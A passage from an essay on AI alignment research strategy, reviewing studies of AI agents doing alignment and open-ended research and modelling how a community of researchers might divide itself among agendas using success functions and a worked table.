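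Sharing results seems to have helped. On sycophancy, teams closed 23% of the gap when the agents could read one another's findings and 17% when they could not, but one run of each kind is too few to tell whether the difference is real. By contrast, scientists in Zollman's model sometimes did better when they saw fewer of their colleagues' results.

### From a benchmark to an agenda

These success rates apply to problems that Chen and colleagues selected because agents could make measurable progress on them. Every failure had to have benchmarks, and for each failure they chose a model with plenty of room to improve. They excluded cases where a model scored close to zero, because the model might lack the ability the test required. These are sensible choices for an experiment, but they make the results a poor guide to how often work on alignment problems in general succeeds.

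The definition of success was also fairly lenient. The check for damage could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A developer who could not accept that loss would count fewer successes in the same data.

The same model did badly at more open-ended research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers on machine learning and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. The original authors graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

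Two failures in two attempts reveal little about the success rate, since the 95% interval extends to 84%. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But how the agents failed is informative. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They asked for dozens of automated reviews, none of which recommended acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Since they didn't use the budget they had, a larger one would hardly have helped, which means their success function was already flat. A second model working on one of the two questions produced similar results.

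An agent working on a benchmark can find out within an hour whether an idea worked, then try again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that agents cannot use this kind of trial and error to choose hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question. Chen and colleagues expect a similar problem within alignment, because some failures may appear only when a system works on a task for days, which would make each test slow and expensive. Other failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet.

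A whole agenda usually combines both kinds of work. Suppose an agenda needs all ten of its parts to succeed, and each independently has a 90% chance. The agenda then has a 35% chance of success. If one of the parts can't be tested and has only a 10% chance, the agenda's chance falls to 4%. Someone who measured the nine testable parts perfectly would still know very little about the agenda's prospects.

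The narrow results are more useful for iterative alignment, which mostly involves correcting measurable behavior. Chen and colleagues found that their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Repeating such tests with larger capability gaps between the two models could show how quickly success rates fall as conditions become less like those in which researchers measured them.

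### Choosing a division without knowing the curves

A community that cannot estimate its success functions may still be able to narrow them down to a range. The following calculations use Kitcher's exponential function with invented figures. A community of 100 researchers is divided between two agendas, at most one of which can work. Both agendas have the same responsiveness k, and the researchers know only that the first agenda's ceiling is between one third and three times the second's.

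The best number of people on the first agenda is between 39 and 61 if k is 0.05, but could be anything from 0 to 100 if k is 0.01. Kitcher's correction for unequal ceilings moves ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k) people from an even split to the first agenda. When the first ceiling is three times the second, that is 11 people at k = 0.05 and 55 at k = 0.01. An even split leaves only 50 people to move, so at k = 0.01 everyone should work on the first agenda.

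With ceilings of 60% and 20%, the community's chances of success are as follows.

| Responsiveness k | Best division (I/II) | Chance of success | Chance with an even split | Chance with everyone on I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 61/39 | 74.3% | 73.4% | 59.6% |
| 0.02 | 77/23 | 54.5% | 50.6% | 51.9% |
| 0.01 | 100/0 | 37.9% | 31.5% | 37.9% |

At k = 0.05, researchers who didn't know which agenda was better could split evenly and lose less than one percentage point, so a survey to find out which one was three times as promising would hardly be worth its cost. At k = 0.01, the same information would gain them more than six points. The gain from ranking agendas therefore depends on the agendas' responsiveness, which existing surveys don't measure.

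In this example, underestimating k does more harm than overestimating it. If the researchers believe that k is 0.05 and it is really 0.01, they will put 61 people on the first agenda and 39 on the second, and lose 4 points. If they make the opposite mistake, they will put everyone on the first agenda and lose 15. If they think the two values equally likely, the best division is 71 and 29, which loses about 2 points if k is 0.01 and less than 1 if it is 0.05. Uncertainty about k is therefore a reason to leave some people on the less promising agenda.

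If k is 0.05, researchers who compete for a shared prize would put too few people on the second agenda. They would settle at 85 on the first and 15 on the second, for a 70% chance of success. If k is 0.01, they would all stay on the first agenda, which is where they should be.

These figures give some support to the view that rough rankings are enough. The correction, as a share of the workforce, depends on k times N, so doubling the number of people has the same effect as doubling k. If technical AI safety grew from 300 to 600 people in three years, an error about two agendas' relative promise now matters less than it did, unless the number of agendas grew just as quickly. Researchers would also correct some of their errors as they learned which work was making progress.

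The opposing case is that alignment researchers lack comparable past examples. Crystallographers could look at other molecules, but no alignment agenda has a track record with the future systems it is meant for. The nearest substitute is success on benchmarks with present models, and nobody knows how similar that is to success with future ones. Without a track record, the community cannot tell whether it is in the first row of the table or the last.

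People who know this little could default to Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic function, which gives yet another answer. If one agenda has three times the other's ceiling and their difficulties are otherwise equally uncertain, it should get 75 people and the other 25, however wide the range of possible difficulties. As with Suppes's budget, the best division assigns people to every plausible agenda.

That advice could be badly wrong for agendas that need a critical mass, as O'Brien and colleagues believe several do. Suppose that 100 people could work on four agendas, each with at most a 25% chance of success, and that only one of them can work. With diminishing returns and k = 0.05, putting 25 people on each gives a 71% chance that one succeeds, and putting all 100 on one gives 25%. If each agenda instead has an S-shaped success function and needs 100 people to reach its maximum, four teams of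 25 have a combined 16% chance of success, while a single team of 100 still has a 25% chance.
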